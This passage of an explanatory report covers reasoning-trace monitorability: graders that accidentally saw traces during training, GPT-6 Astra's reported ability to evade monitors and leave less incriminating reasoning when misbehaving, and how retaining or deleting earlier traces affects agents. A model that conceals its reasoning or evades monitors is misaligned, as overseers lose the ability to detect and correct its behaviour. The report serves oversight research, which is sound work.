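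Another approach is to grade the trace for openness. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) includes a version of this, in which a judge model's verdicts steer training toward more revealing traces. Its aim is opposite to that of OpenAI's penalty, but the danger is similar because a judge can reward only what looks like disclosure.

Training settings unrelated to graders can also affect the trace. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, compared two training runs in which a model learned to cheat on programming tasks. The traces matched the cheating in the run without a KL penalty, but not in the run with one. A KL penalty discourages a model from drifting too far from its original behavior, and it usually applies to the trace as well as the answer. It may therefore have preserved innocent-looking reasoning while the reward changed what the model did, although two runs aren't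 enough to establish this.

### Graders that saw traces by accident

A developer that has decided not to grade traces can still do it by mistake. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had let reward code read the traces in about 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. These episodes involved office work, using a computer through its graphical interface, and a small set of science and mathematics tasks. In some cases, a preference model, which scores how good a response seems, read the traces. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

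Anthropic said it didn't know whether this had significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning. It reported that the model solved mathematics problems just as well when researchers replaced its trace with a paraphrase, which suggests that the model wasn't using a private code. But that test can't detect thoughts that training has taught a model to leave out of its trace.

Two other cases appear in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a post by Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. An earlier error had exposed traces to graders in fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples, mostly near the end of training. Graders had also seen Claude Opus 4's traces, apparently because Anthropic hadn't clearly decided whether to prevent it. Redwood thought that inspecting 100 random grader inputs would probably have caught the larger error.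 That is right, because if 8% of inputs contain a trace, the chance of seeing none in 100 is about 1 in 4,000. At 0.01%, the same inspection would find a trace only about 1% of the time.

Redwood added that Anthropic's safety assessment didn't depend much on monitoring traces, and praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the mistake. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had made the same mistake. It had built a system to detect graders with access to traces, and had run that system on past training. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the faulty grader had handled 1.5% of attempts.

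According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, OpenAI looked for damage in two main ways. It checked whether access to the trace changed the graders' scores and found no clear effect. It also tracked its monitorability score through the affected part of training, and the score stayed fairly constant. OpenAI reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and again saw no effect on the monitorability score, but it didn't rerun the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

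The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI that serious damage was unlikely. The evidence removed about 80% of the concern the news would otherwise have raised about deploying the models. But a rare, important effect was still possible. Suppose 0.1% of the affected attempts by GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned a dangerous goal, and the grader marked down only those. That would be 15 in every million attempts overall (the review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake), too few for either test to detect. Training runs are so large that the model might still learn to stop mentioning the goal. The reviewer estimated a roughly 3% chance that something like this had happened.

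OpenAI also described experiments in which similar pressure did not change some features of traces, such as how confident they sounded. All but one of these experiments involved more affected samples than any of the released models had. The reviewer found this evidence compelling for the features OpenAI tested, but suspected that others, such as rare mentions of bad goals, might change under less pressure. Outsiders can't work out how much pressure the released models received, because OpenAI keeps the amount of training secret.

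The accidents may also matter less than ordinary practice. Developers often train new models on text from old ones, which can pass on habits of concealment that the old models learned from grading, even if graders never see the new models' traces. Anthropic says Mythos Preview learned early in its training from transcripts of earlier models, which had learned from still earlier ones, going back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their traces.

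### GPT-6 Astra

A model with enough control over its trace might also hide its reasoning deliberately. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that 13 reasoning models had very little such control. Its researchers built more than 13,000 tasks by pairing standard problems with instructions about the trace, such as to use only lowercase letters or avoid a particular word. The models followed these instructions in 0.1% to 15.4% of traces, depending on the model. They often noted in the trace that they were not following the instruction, but still didn't correct it.

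Larger models had somewhat more control over their reasoning, but longer reasoning and further training reduced it. In one 7-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning cut the score by more than a factor of ten. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores slightly. OpenAI found the results reassuring, though it acknowledged that following an instruction about lowercase letters is only a stand-in for concealing a bad goal.

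The March study was reassuring, but six months later OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, 2026, reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. The Stack reported that Astra was significantly less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths. According to the news site Forkast, the controllability score rose from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% for Astra, far above any score in the March study.

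OpenAI tested Astra in ordinary conditions and in adversarial ones that gave it an incentive to evade monitoring. In the standard tests, Astra's traces contained less incriminating information when it misbehaved, according to the system card as quoted in the forum post *Astra is hard to monitor*. OpenAI concluded that models of Astra's class could evade its monitors in adversarial conditions, which largely meant that researchers had told the model to do so. It saw no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text, and suggested that the risk might be largely confined to tasks that need less reasoning. Nobody has established how often Astra would try to evade a monitor without being told to.

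OpenAI also said that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. But the company had warned in March that evaluations could overestimate the safety of a model able to reshape its reasoning, so the result is weaker evidence wherever the evaluations relied on reading traces.

The cause of the decrease is unclear. OpenAI's stated policy is not to apply optimization pressure directly to the traces of its frontier reasoning models, which rules out letting automated graders score them. Its detection system should make accidental violations easier to catch. If OpenAI followed this policy for Astra, something other than direct grading made the traces less informative.

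One candidate is the model's design. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, which Forkast calls recurrent depth. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before it produces a token, so it can do more computation without writing anything down. Baker and colleagues had already listed designs that use more computation per token as a possible threat to monitoring.

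Several experts told Fortune they feared that other companies would copy Astra's technique and take it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps. Astra itself was not necessarily their main worry. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

To find out how much the loops matter, researchers would need to compare Astra with a version that had the same training but no loops. They would need further comparisons to measure the effects of rewarding answers and of training on older models' traces. Outsiders can't run these comparisons because they don't have Astra's weights or training data.

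## How earlier reasoning is kept, dropped or sent back

Training shapes what a model writes in its trace, but the harness (the software that assembles the model's input and runs its tools) helps determine whether the model reads that trace again. Retention leaves the traces of earlier turns in the context, while deletion removes them but keeps the visible messages, actions and results.

### One conversation under three rules

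Suppose a user asks which part of Lisbon to stay in, and the model recommends Alfama. The user then asks for a room there on Friday. The model reasons again, calls a hotel search tool and gets three results. It now has to pick a room. The table lists each piece of text so far and whether the model receives it under each of three rules.

| Text so far | Keep every trace | Keep only the current tool loop's trace | Keep no traces |
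|---|---|---|---|
| First request: "Which part of Lisbon should I stay in? I can pay €120 a night." | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| First trace: "Baixa is flat but mostly over budget. Alfama fits. Graça is the backup." | Yes | No | No |
| First answer: "Try Alfama." | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second request: "Find me a room there for Friday." | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second trace: "The €120 has to cover €4 of city tax, so search up to €116." | Yes | Yes | No |
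| Tool call: search Alfama, Friday, at most €116 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tool result: rooms at €98, €110 and €115 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Without any traces, the model sees a limit of €116 but not the reason for it. It might subtract the tax a second time and reject the €115 room. Keeping the trace of the current tool loop (the tool calls and results within a single turn) prevents that mistake. But the model still won't know that it had chosen Graça as a backup, so if the rooms in Alfama are taken, it has to consider the other areas again.

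Li, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model*, write such rules as an operation on the conversation. Turn $t$ consists of a trace $c_t$ and everything else the model produced, $s_t$. For a chosen set of turns $A$,

$$D_A(m)_t = \begin{cases} (\bot, s_t) & \text{if } t \in A \\ (c_t, s_t) & \text{if } t \notin A \end{cases}$$

where $m$ is the conversation and $\bot$ marks a missing trace. If $A$ is empty, the model gets everything. If $A$ contains every turn before the current one, the model gets only the current trace, which is the usual form of deletion.

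Developers usually keep the reasoning from the current tool loop because the model has only paused to wait for a result, and that reasoning contains the plan behind the tool call. The June 2026 version of OpenAI's guide *Reasoning models* advises customers to send back all the reasoning, tool calls and tool results since the last user message, so that the model can continue with fewer tokens and perform better. The service can also enforce this. In *About returnining 'reasoning item' when using function calling with reasoning models*, a developer on OpenAI's forum described getting an error when a tool call was sent back without its reasoning.

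Anthropic advises customers not to interrupt a tool loop, but for Claude Fable 5.1 it offers a setting that drops invalid reasoning traces even while a tool call is waiting for its result. Li and colleagues' statement that providers reject requests that drop the current loop's trace is therefore no longer true of every service.

### The defaults in late 2026

Early reasoning models generally dropped old reasoning traces. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* describes a conversation with o3 and o4-mini in which the visible text carries over but the reasoning doesn't. According to documentation that a customer quotes in *Responses API Context Management*, sending the old reasoning back made no difference because the model wasn't shown it. GPT-5.5 still wasn't shown old reasoning in June 2026.

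GPT-5.6 reversed the default, according to the November 2026 version of OpenAI's guide. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* lists the same capability for the GPT-6 models but doesn't give their default. Customers can find out from the response, which includes the rule the model used.

Anthropic made a similar change. In August 2025, it told customers that they only had to return reasoning during tool use and that its service could strip the rest. According to Clawdemy's *Cheatsheet*, a third-party guide, Claude models from Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 onwards keep all earlier reasoning by default, while older ones keep only the last turn's. Notes by spinchange on Anthropic's documentation give the same dividing line. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026), which concerns Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 among others, Anthropic also says it normally keeps reasoning in Claude Code's history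 so that Claude can see why it made earlier edits and tool calls.

The Chinese developer Qwen sets the default in the chat template, the code that turns a list of messages into the text the model reads. *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) reports that the templates for Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 remove earlier reasoning. These are open-weight models, so anyone who runs them can change the template.

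| Developer | Models | Traces from earlier turns, by default |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Before GPT-5.6, including o3, o4-mini and GPT-5.5 | Dropped |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 | Kept |
| Anthropic | Opus up to 4.1, Sonnet up to 4.5, Haiku up to 4.5 | Only the last turn's kept |
| Anthropic | Opus from 4.5, Sonnet from 4.6 | Kept |
| Google | Gemini | Unclear |
| DeepSeek | Current thinking mode | Kept if the model called a tool, otherwise dropped |
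| Qwen | Qwen3, Qwen3.5 | Dropped |

Li and colleagues published their own table in November 2026, but it is too coarse because it gives only one default per provider. It lists OpenAI as keeping reasoning between related models, which is true of GPT-5.6 but not of earlier models. It lists Anthropic as stripping reasoning from old turns, which was true in 2025 but is wrong for its recent Opus and Sonnet models. They also say that DeepSeek's service ignores old traces, but DeepSeek's documentation makes an exception for turns with tool calls, which their study is about. These errors don't affect their measurements, because they ran open-weight models on their own machines and set the rules for handling earlier reasoning themselves.

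In their entry for Google, they report that Gemini's service uses encrypted "thought signatures", skips validation for old turns and warns of degradation. This doesn't establish what Gemini does with an old trace that the customer sends back, because the service could skip checking whether the trace is present and still let the model read it.

### The gains developers claim

OpenAI claims the largest improvement. *The builder's guide to GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, with the standard harness, and 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction, which replaces old history with a shorter version. The second setup also used about one-sixth as many output tokens. The guide gives no score for either change alone, so these figures don't show how much of the gain came from retained reasoning.

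OpenAI also says that it trained GPT-5.6 to work with both features. An older model without that training might gain less from seeing its earlier reasoning.

An earlier, more modest claim concerns SWE-bench, a collection of real programming problems. OpenAI's documentation, as quoted by bennetbo (2026) in *open_ai*, reports a 3% improvement from its newer Responses API over its older programming interface, with the same prompt and setup. The newer interface lets customers return reasoning, but it differs in other ways too. A SWE-bench problem also usually consists of one request followed by a long tool loop, so any benefit from reasoning would come mostly from the current turn, and the result is weak evidence about keeping traces from previous turns.

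OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* says more generally that retention improves quality over several turns. It advises customers to keep all traces if a task's goals, assumptions and priorities are stable, and to use only the current turn's if the earlier reasoning no longer matters. That seems sensible, because if the user in Lisbon decides to go to Porto instead, the old comparison of neighborhoods only gives the model more text to read.

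Anthropic's simplest recommended form of compaction discards every earlier reasoning trace and keeps only a summary of the session. Anthropic says, however, that it trains Claude on long tasks with this method, and that for most workloads it performs about as well as more elaborate ones. If so, a model can often do without the exact words of its old reasoning if it has a good summary and practice working from one.

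All of these claims come from companies describing their own products, and none isolates the effect of keeping traces from earlier turns.

### The cost of rereading

The customer pays for old text every time the model rereads it. According to OpenAI's *Conversation state*, this is true even when OpenAI stores the conversation and the customer sends only the new message.

Suppose a session has $N$ turns, and in each the model writes $r$ tokens of reasoning and $v$ tokens of visible text. On turn $k$ it rereads what it wrote on the previous $k-1$ turns. Ignoring the user's messages, the total is

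$$(r+v)\sum_{k=1}^{N}(k-1) = (r+v)\,\frac{N(N-1)}{2}$$

With 20 turns, the sum is 190. If $r$ is 1,500 and $v$ is 300, the model rereads $190 \times 1{,}800 = 342{,}000$ tokens when the software keeps the traces and $190 \times 300 = 57{,}000$ when it drops them. The model wrote only 36,000 tokens in total. Tool calls would increase the rereading, since the model also rereads the earlier text after each result.

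OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists prices of \$10 per million input tokens and \$50 per million output tokens. At those prices, rereading costs \$3.42 with the traces and \$0.57 without them. Writing the 36,000 tokens costs \$1.80, so in the session with traces, the customer would pay almost twice as much for rereading as for writing.

Prompt caching makes this much cheaper. The provider keeps the key-value cache between requests and reuses it when the next request begins with the same text. *GPT-6 Astra Is Live*, a page by the reseller APIYI, which says its prices match OpenAI's, lists cache reads at \$1 per million tokens, a tenth of the normal input price. Providers may also charge for writing text to the cache. OpenAI charges 1.25 times the normal input price for this with GPT-5.6, and the next figures assume the same multiplier for Astra.

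| | Traces kept | Traces dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens reread | 342,000 | 57,000 |
| Cost without caching | \$3.42 | \$0.57 |
| Cost with caching | \$0.74 | \$0.12 |

Here the customer pays the higher rate the first time the model rereads a piece of text and the cached rate after that. Caching reduces the extra cost of keeping traces from \$2.85 to about 61 cents.

That 61 cents would buy only about 12,000 output tokens, or around 645 for each turn after the first. If dropping the traces makes the model write more than that to redo its reasoning, which could easily happen, the customer saves nothing. OpenAI's lower token count on ARC-AGI-3 is some evidence for this, though compaction may explain part of it, and Anthropic warns that dropping reasoning can significantly increase output tokens.

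### Why deleting one old trace can be expensive

Removing a trace invalidates the cache from that point on, so the model has to process all the later text again. That is little extra work when the latest trace is dropped at the end of every turn, because only a short answer comes after it, but it is much more when the trace is from much further back.

Suppose the software in the 20-turn session keeps all the traces until the last turn and then removes only the first one. The model has 1,500 fewer tokens to read, which saves \$0.0015 a turn at the cached price. But it has to reprocess 30,900 tokens that it would otherwise have read from the cache, which costs an extra 36 cents. The conversation would have to continue for more than 230 turns before the deletion saved money overall.

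Removing all 19 old traces at once is much cheaper because there's less text left to reprocess. It adds less than 2 cents to the cost of that turn and saves nearly 3 cents on every later one. Anthropic's *Context editing* recommends removing enough text each time to justify losing the cache, and has a setting for the minimum amount.

Deleting traces adds the least processing after the cache has expired, because the provider then has to process the whole conversation again anyway. OpenAI says caches for GPT-5.6 last at least 30 minutes. In March 2026 Anthropic tried to take advantage of cache expiry by clearing old reasoning from Claude Code sessions that had been idle for over an hour, but a bug made the change go badly wrong.

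### When the conversation changes or moves

A provider may reject a trace that a customer sends back, so even a customer who keeps every trace can lose some. Anthropic runs its check for edited conversations on every account that uses Claude Fable 5.2 or Claude Mythos 5.2. For Fable 5.1 and the 5.5 versions of Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, it checks only accounts created since August 31, 2026. Anthropic says people trying to distill its models had edited conversations to get Claude to print its hidden reasoning.

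Ordinary software can fail this check by accident. Some applications put the current time in the model's instructions and update it with every request, which invalidates every trace in the conversation. Others add a reminder after each tool result and delete it later. By default the service returns an error, but the customer can have it drop the affected traces and continue. Anthropic now provides ways to add instructions or change the available tools without altering earlier text, which also preserves the cache.

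Anthropic's customers can delete reasoning traces from the start of the history, but deleting one from the middle invalidates all the later ones, because each trace contains a record of the one before. OpenAI is less strict, since deleting whole items from the history doesn't by itself make a later trace fail its check for edits.

Reasoning can also be dropped when a customer changes models. According to OpenAI's guide, reasoning doesn't carry over between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, even if the customer has asked to keep all of it. The three sizes of GPT-5.6 can reuse each other's reasoning, but OpenAI also says in the guide that it drops reasoning when a conversation moves to a less capable model in the same family. These two rules seem to conflict, and OpenAI doesn't explain how they fit together, so a customer would have to check which traces the service removed. Anthropic also drops any trace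 that the new model isn't allowed to read, and the request continues without it.

When a conversation moves to another company's model, the new company can't decrypt the first company's traces. The new model gets only the visible messages, tool calls and results, and has to infer the reasons behind them. This matters for services that pass requests between providers to save money or avoid outages. Li and colleagues say that these services commonly delete the whole reasoning history when they forward a conversation. A user might not know that the model changed partway through, or that the new one lacks the earlier reasoning.

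A new model might not treat its predecessor's reasoning traces as the predecessor did, even if it could read them. But open-weight models' traces are ordinary text, so a developer can at least try passing them to the new model.

### Compaction and memory features

History can't accumulate indefinitely, because every context window has a limit. Compaction makes room, typically by replacing some or all of the old history with a summary. OpenAI offers compaction as a separate request, described in its *Compact conversation*, and can also do it automatically. Anthropic offers a version that summarizes older turns, keeps the most recent ones word for word, and can prepare the summary while the agent keeps working.

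Deletion removes only traces, while compaction can also replace visible messages, tool calls and results with a summary. However, that summary can preserve information from a trace that deletion would lose. In the Lisbon example, it might read, "The user wants a room in Alfama on Friday for up to €120 a night, including tax. Graça is the backup." The backup would then be available to the model without the trace that mentioned it. But if the summary left out the tax, the model could repeat the mistake it made when it had no traces.

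A summary keeps only the earlier reasoning that the summarizer can read and selects as important. Because it is a new description, it can also introduce errors that weren't in the original. Retaining the original reasoning avoids these errors because the model gets the same words it wrote.

Customers can combine compaction with keeping reasoning traces, but not in every arrangement. A customer might summarize the oldest turns and keep the recent ones with their traces. On Claude models that check whether the earlier conversation has changed, those traces then fail the check, because the model wrote them before the history was summarized. The customer has to remove the traces or let Anthropic do the compaction on its own servers, where the change doesn't count as an edit. Either way, compaction resets the cache from the point where the summary begins.

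The "memory" features in chat products are separate from the retention of reasoning traces. They store facts about the user, such as a peanut allergy or a preference for short answers, and add them to the context of later conversations. A chatbot might have the allergy in its context months later but have no access to the reasoning behind the reply it gave a minute ago. Turning off a memory feature doesn't delete the traces in the current conversation, and a model that reads all its old traces may still start the next conversation with no information about the user.

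## What keeping earlier reasoning does to task performance

Between March 26 and April 10, 2026, a bug in Claude Code deleted reasoning that the model was supposed to keep. To make idle sessions cheaper to resume, Anthropic designed the software to clear older reasoning once if a session had been idle for more than an hour, then go back to sending the full history. Instead, it cleared older reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session, leaving only the most recent block.

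The bug could also affect work in progress. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, the software started a new turn and dropped the reasoning behind the unfinished work. Claude carried on with less and less of its reasoning about what it was doing. Users complained that it was forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools, and Anthropic attributes these complaints to the bug. The repeated deletions also invalidated the cache, which Anthropic believes made some users reach their usage limits sooner.

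The complaints are suggestive, but they don't establish how much the missing reasoning mattered, because Anthropic had also lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort on March 4. It didn't restore the default until April 7, so the lower setting was in place for all but about three days of the bug. On April 16, Anthropic made a third change, adding an instruction to write less. It measured a 3% drop on one evaluation from that instruction but published no separate figure for the bug. Anthropic didn't reproduce the complaints in its own tests at first, partly because two unrelated experiments masked the bug. The bug also affected only sessions that had gone idle at least once.

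### Coding agents that lose their reasoning

A controlled experiment on other coding agents gives some idea of what the bug might have done. In *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting*, Vallecillos-Ruiz, Bouzenia and colleagues (2026) ran two agents, both using DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on 100 real software problems from SWE-bench Verified. In each step, an agent reasons, makes one or more tool calls, and receives the results. The researchers deleted the reasoning either immediately after each step or two steps later, but kept the tool calls and results.

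| Reasoning deleted | Mini-SWE-agent: problems solved | Trae agent: problems solved | Mini-SWE-agent: change in steps | Trae agent: change in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (average of five runs) | 72.6 | 74.6 | | |
| All, after two steps | 74 | 72 | +11% | −4% |
| All, immediately | 75 | 77 | +105% | +35% |

The agents solved about the same number of problems in every case, and deleting older reasoning did not significantly change the number of steps they took. But when they also lost their latest reasoning, one agent took twice as many steps and the other took a third more. They also reread material nearly twice as often.

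The Claude Code bug falls between these two conditions, because it usually left only the latest block of reasoning. If Claude behaved like these agents, it would have finished most of its tasks but sometimes repeated itself, which is roughly what users described. The repetition would barely affect a score that counts only solved problems. The comparison is loose, though, since Claude is a different model and Claude Code's users often come back with further requests, which never happens in this experiment.

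Tool results were harder to do without than earlier reasoning. When the researchers deleted all of them after two steps, the agents took 19% and 73% more steps, partly because they went back to fetch what they had lost. An agent that still has a file's contents can work out again why it wanted to change line 40, but it usually can't reconstruct the file from its old reasoning. The researchers caution that the comparison wasn't like for like, because tool results also contain more text than reasoning.

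### The same deletion in eight models

All those results come from a single model, and models turn out to differ enormously. Li and colleagues tested eight open-weight models on tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark in which a model carries out requests by calling software tools. Each task had between two and eight turns. Five models attempted all 794 tasks and the other three attempted 200, and each ran three times under three conditions:

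- Retention: the model received all its earlier traces.
- Full deletion: it lost the traces of every earlier turn.
- Partial deletion: it lost the traces of the first 40% of turns and kept the rest.

The model always kept its trace for the current tool loop, along with all earlier actions and results. The benchmark's official checker then judged whether the session had succeeded, without any information about the condition. Li and colleagues define a model's sensitivity to deletion as

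$$\Delta = S_{\text{retention}} - S_{\text{deletion}}$$

where $S$ is the percentage of sessions that succeeded and the deletion is full. A positive number means that the model did better with its old reasoning.

| Model | Retention | Full deletion | Partial deletion | Sensitivity (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 51.8% | 0.5% | 14.7% | +51.3 | +47.2 to +55.3 |
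| GLM-Z1-9B | 19.2% | 2.7% | 6.3% | +16.5 | +13.1 to +20.1 |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 29.1% | 27.8% | 23.8% | +1.3 | −1.3 to +3.9 |
| Ling-mini-2.0 | 15.3% | 15.3% | 15.4% | −0.1 | −4.3 to +4.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.3% | 40.5% | 39.2% | −0.2 | −3.0 to +2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.4% | 34.9% | 36.2% | −0.5 | −3.2 to +2.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 34.4% | 37.4% | 35.4% | −3.1 | −5.8 to −0.4 |
| R1-Distill-14B | 0.9% | 4.9% | 3.1% | −3.9 | −5.1 to −2.9 |

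Baichuan-M2-32B's success rate fell from about half its sessions to 3 out of 573. The losses in its three runs were 53.0, 47.2 and 53.8 points, so the drop was not due to chance. The model lost 64.7 points on the basic tasks but only 7.8 on tasks where a tool it needed was missing.

R1-Distill-14B did better without its earlier reasoning, succeeding in 92 of 1,892 sessions, compared with 17 of 1,852 when it kept that reasoning. The difference is too large to be chance, but the model could barely do the tasks either way, so the result is weak evidence about models that can do them.

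Deleting an agent's earlier reasoning can also make it use many more tool calls without changing whether it succeeds, an effect that success rates don't measure. On one task, Qwen3-8B succeeded both with and without its old reasoning, but it needed 6 tool calls with it and 410 without it. On another task, it needed only one extra call without it. The agent apparently worked out the same plan again each time, but the number of extra calls this took varied widely.

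In other sessions, the model got stuck in a loop. Li and colleagues found that R1-Distill-14B made exactly the same call at least twice in 16.8% of sessions with retention, 22.7% with full deletion and 66.4% with partial deletion. In one session the model requested the same directory listing 418 times. Partial deletion removes less text than full deletion, but it caused far more looping. Li and colleagues suggest that the change partway through a session disrupts this model. A service that switches a conversation to another provider partway through could cause such a change.

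Silent failure is harder to spot because the session log contains no errors or suspicious repetition. On one task, Baichuan-M2-32B made four calls and finished correctly when it kept its old reasoning. Without that reasoning, it changed to a directory called "temp" and stopped, leaving the task unfinished. Deleting old reasoning also reduced the share of sessions in which GLM-Z1-9B repeated itself from 15.0% to 7.8%, even though its success rate fell sharply.

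Li and colleagues interpret these failures as a loss of continuity. They argue that old traces mainly keep a model on its own line of reasoning rather than store facts for it. Their main evidence is that deleting more of the history didn't do more harm. On a set of 200 tasks, Qwen3-32B succeeded between 53.0% and 56.5% of the time whether it kept all, some or none of its old reasoning. But because deletion didn't hurt Qwen3-32B at all, this result can't show what old reasoning does for a model that needs it. The same experiment on Baichuan-M2-32B would be much more informative. The limited evidence from that model suggests that deleting more does more harm, since it lost 37 points with partial deletion and 51 with full deletion.

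### Whether training explains the spread

Three of the models have 32 billion parameters, but their sensitivities are −0.2, +1.3 and +51.3, so size doesn't explain the differences. The format of each model's training conversations is a more promising explanation. If those conversations never included reasoning from earlier turns, the model was trained to work without it. A model whose training conversations always included earlier reasoning may never have seen a history of tool calls without it, in which case deleting the reasoning would give the model text unlike anything it had learned to continue.

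The Qwen3 results fit the training explanation. Qwen's own chat template removes earlier reasoning, so deleting it gives these models their normal input, and their success rates barely changed. Li and colleagues mention training history as a direction for research but didn't test it. A proper test would involve training two copies of one model, one on conversations with old reasoning traces and the other on the same conversations without them, then running each copy with traces kept and with traces deleted. For now, the explanation is plausible but unproven, and it can't be used to predict how a new model will behave.

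The Qwen3 results could also come from a problem with the experimental setup. Li and colleagues passed every request through the model's official chat template, so they would have had to override Qwen3's default to keep earlier reasoning in the retention condition, and they don't describe doing so. If the override was missing or didn't work, the Qwen3 models got the same text in both conditions, which would explain the near-zero difference.

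Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, also tested Qwen3-8B on the multi-turn part of the Berkeley benchmark, with and without its earlier reasoning. They found that keeping the reasoning raised the score by about 3–5% for Qwen3-8B and the smaller Qwen3-4B, and by about 2–5% for reasoning models in general. If these figures are percentage points, as they seem to be, the gain for Qwen3-8B lies outside Li and colleagues' interval for the same model.

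Either study could be off by a few points. Liu and colleagues averaged three runs and found that the random seed alone could shift a multi-turn score by up to about 3%. Putting the entire history into a single user message, when the model expects separate messages, lowered scores by 6–8%, more than keeping the reasoning raised them. Accidental differences like these could easily create or hide a small effect of keeping the reasoning, but they would not easily produce a loss as large as Baichuan-M2-32B's 51 points.

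The importance of format is even clearer in ordinary conversation. In *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) had models pursue goals by talking to simulated people. The model had to get its way in awkward social situations, comfort someone in distress, persuade someone to donate part of a \$2 payment to charity, or buy something cheaply. The researchers ran Qwen3.8-Flash under three conditions: with its earlier traces deleted, with them kept, and with them kept while the model "spoke" by calling a tool and received the other person's reply as the tool's result.

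| Average outcome | Traces deleted | Traces kept, ordinary chat | Traces kept, tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social goal score | 8.19 | 8.01 | 8.66 |
| Emotional support (0 to 4) | 1.69 | 1.61 | 1.90 |
| Donation | \$0.68 | \$0.67 | \$0.76 |
| Buyer's margin | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.73 |

(A margin of 1 means that the buyer paid its target price, and 0 means that it paid the midpoint between its own target and the seller's.)

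In ordinary chat, keeping the old reasoning slightly lowered three of the four outcomes. The donation fell by a cent, and the changes in the donation and the social score were within the variation between repeated runs. Only the drop in emotional support was clearly larger. These results show no general benefit from retention in chat, but they are weak evidence of general harm, and they come from one model talking to simulated partners.

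The model kept its old reasoning in both of the last two columns, but it did better on all four outcomes when the conversation was laid out as tool calls. It also wrote 35–62% less reasoning per decision. Developers train models to carry their reasoning through a tool loop, so the model may have learned to use old reasoning only in this layout. Chen and colleagues didn't test that, and the tool format could have helped in other ways, perhaps by encouraging the model to treat the conversation as a task with an end.

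A result for gpt-oss-20b, the smaller gpt-oss model, may have a similar cause. In *Think or Remember*, Wisznia, Groba Alonso and colleagues (2026) tested it on ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science tasks. It solved 3 of 88 tasks with its earlier reasoning kept and 20 with that reasoning deleted. The old reasoning might have distracted the model, or the model might have been confused because the researchers had built its history in a custom version of its format.

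### Reasoning again and rereading old reasoning

Reasoning could help a model because the model writes it just before acting, or because the model can reread it later. Mouseli and Moayedi separated these two benefits with a small simulated file system. The model has to move every unlocked log file to an archive without touching a locked file. At the start, it gets a list of which files are locked. After its second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job flips the lock on a random file and reports which file it changed, but not whether the file is now locked. The model can work this out by taking the last lock state it was given for that file and flipping it once for each later report about the file. The information it needs stays in the visible history whether or not its earlier reasoning is kept.

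The researchers measured the violation rate $V$, which is the share of the model's attempts to move or delete a file that were aimed at a locked one. They then defined one effect for generating reasoning and another for retaining it:

$$\Delta_{\text{gen}} = V(\text{no reasoning}) - V(\text{reasoning, old text deleted})$$

$$\Delta_{\text{ret}} = V(\text{reasoning, old text deleted}) - V(\text{reasoning, old text kept})$$

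"Old text" here means the earlier traces and whatever the model wrote around its commands. The commands themselves and the system's replies always stay.

Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 22.8% of its attempts. Reasoning before each command cut this by 20.9 percentage points, to about 2%, even though the model lost each trace before the next turn. Keeping the old traces cut it by another 0.5 points, but the interval for that figure includes zero. Qwen3.5-9B showed the same pattern less clearly. Its violation rate was 15.2% without reasoning and between 3.4% and 4.8% with it. Keeping old reasoning did help it complete more tasks.

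The comparison left old traces little room to help, since once the rate was down to 2%, it could realistically fall only about another half a point. Old text did help when the model couldn't reason afresh. The researchers took 400 decisions from earlier sessions and had Qwen3-8B choose a command without writing a new trace. Keeping the old traces and replies reduced its violations from about 5 per 100 decisions to a little over 1. For Qwen3.5-9B, violations fell from about 10 per 100 to just over 1, though caution explains some of the improvement. That model made 24 safe moves of log files with its old traces and no new ones, compared with 67 with new reasoning and no old traces.

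Old traces were also more useful in longer sessions. In sessions twice as long, with sixteen turns and seven lock changes, Qwen3-8B's violation rate was 4.6% with new reasoning alone and 1.7% when it also had its old traces. Keeping only the visible replies didn't help. Old traces probably help more in longer sessions because the model has more announcements to count and more chances to miscount, and a trace from a few turns ago already contains much of the count.

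Most real agent sessions are far longer than sixteen turns, and many lose their early tool results to compaction. Mouseli and Moayedi acknowledge that old reasoning may matter more after compaction, since the model can no longer reconstruct everything from the visible record. The 0.5-point result comes from one model on a short task with a complete record, so it shouldn't be taken as a general estimate of the value of retention.

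### Outdated notes

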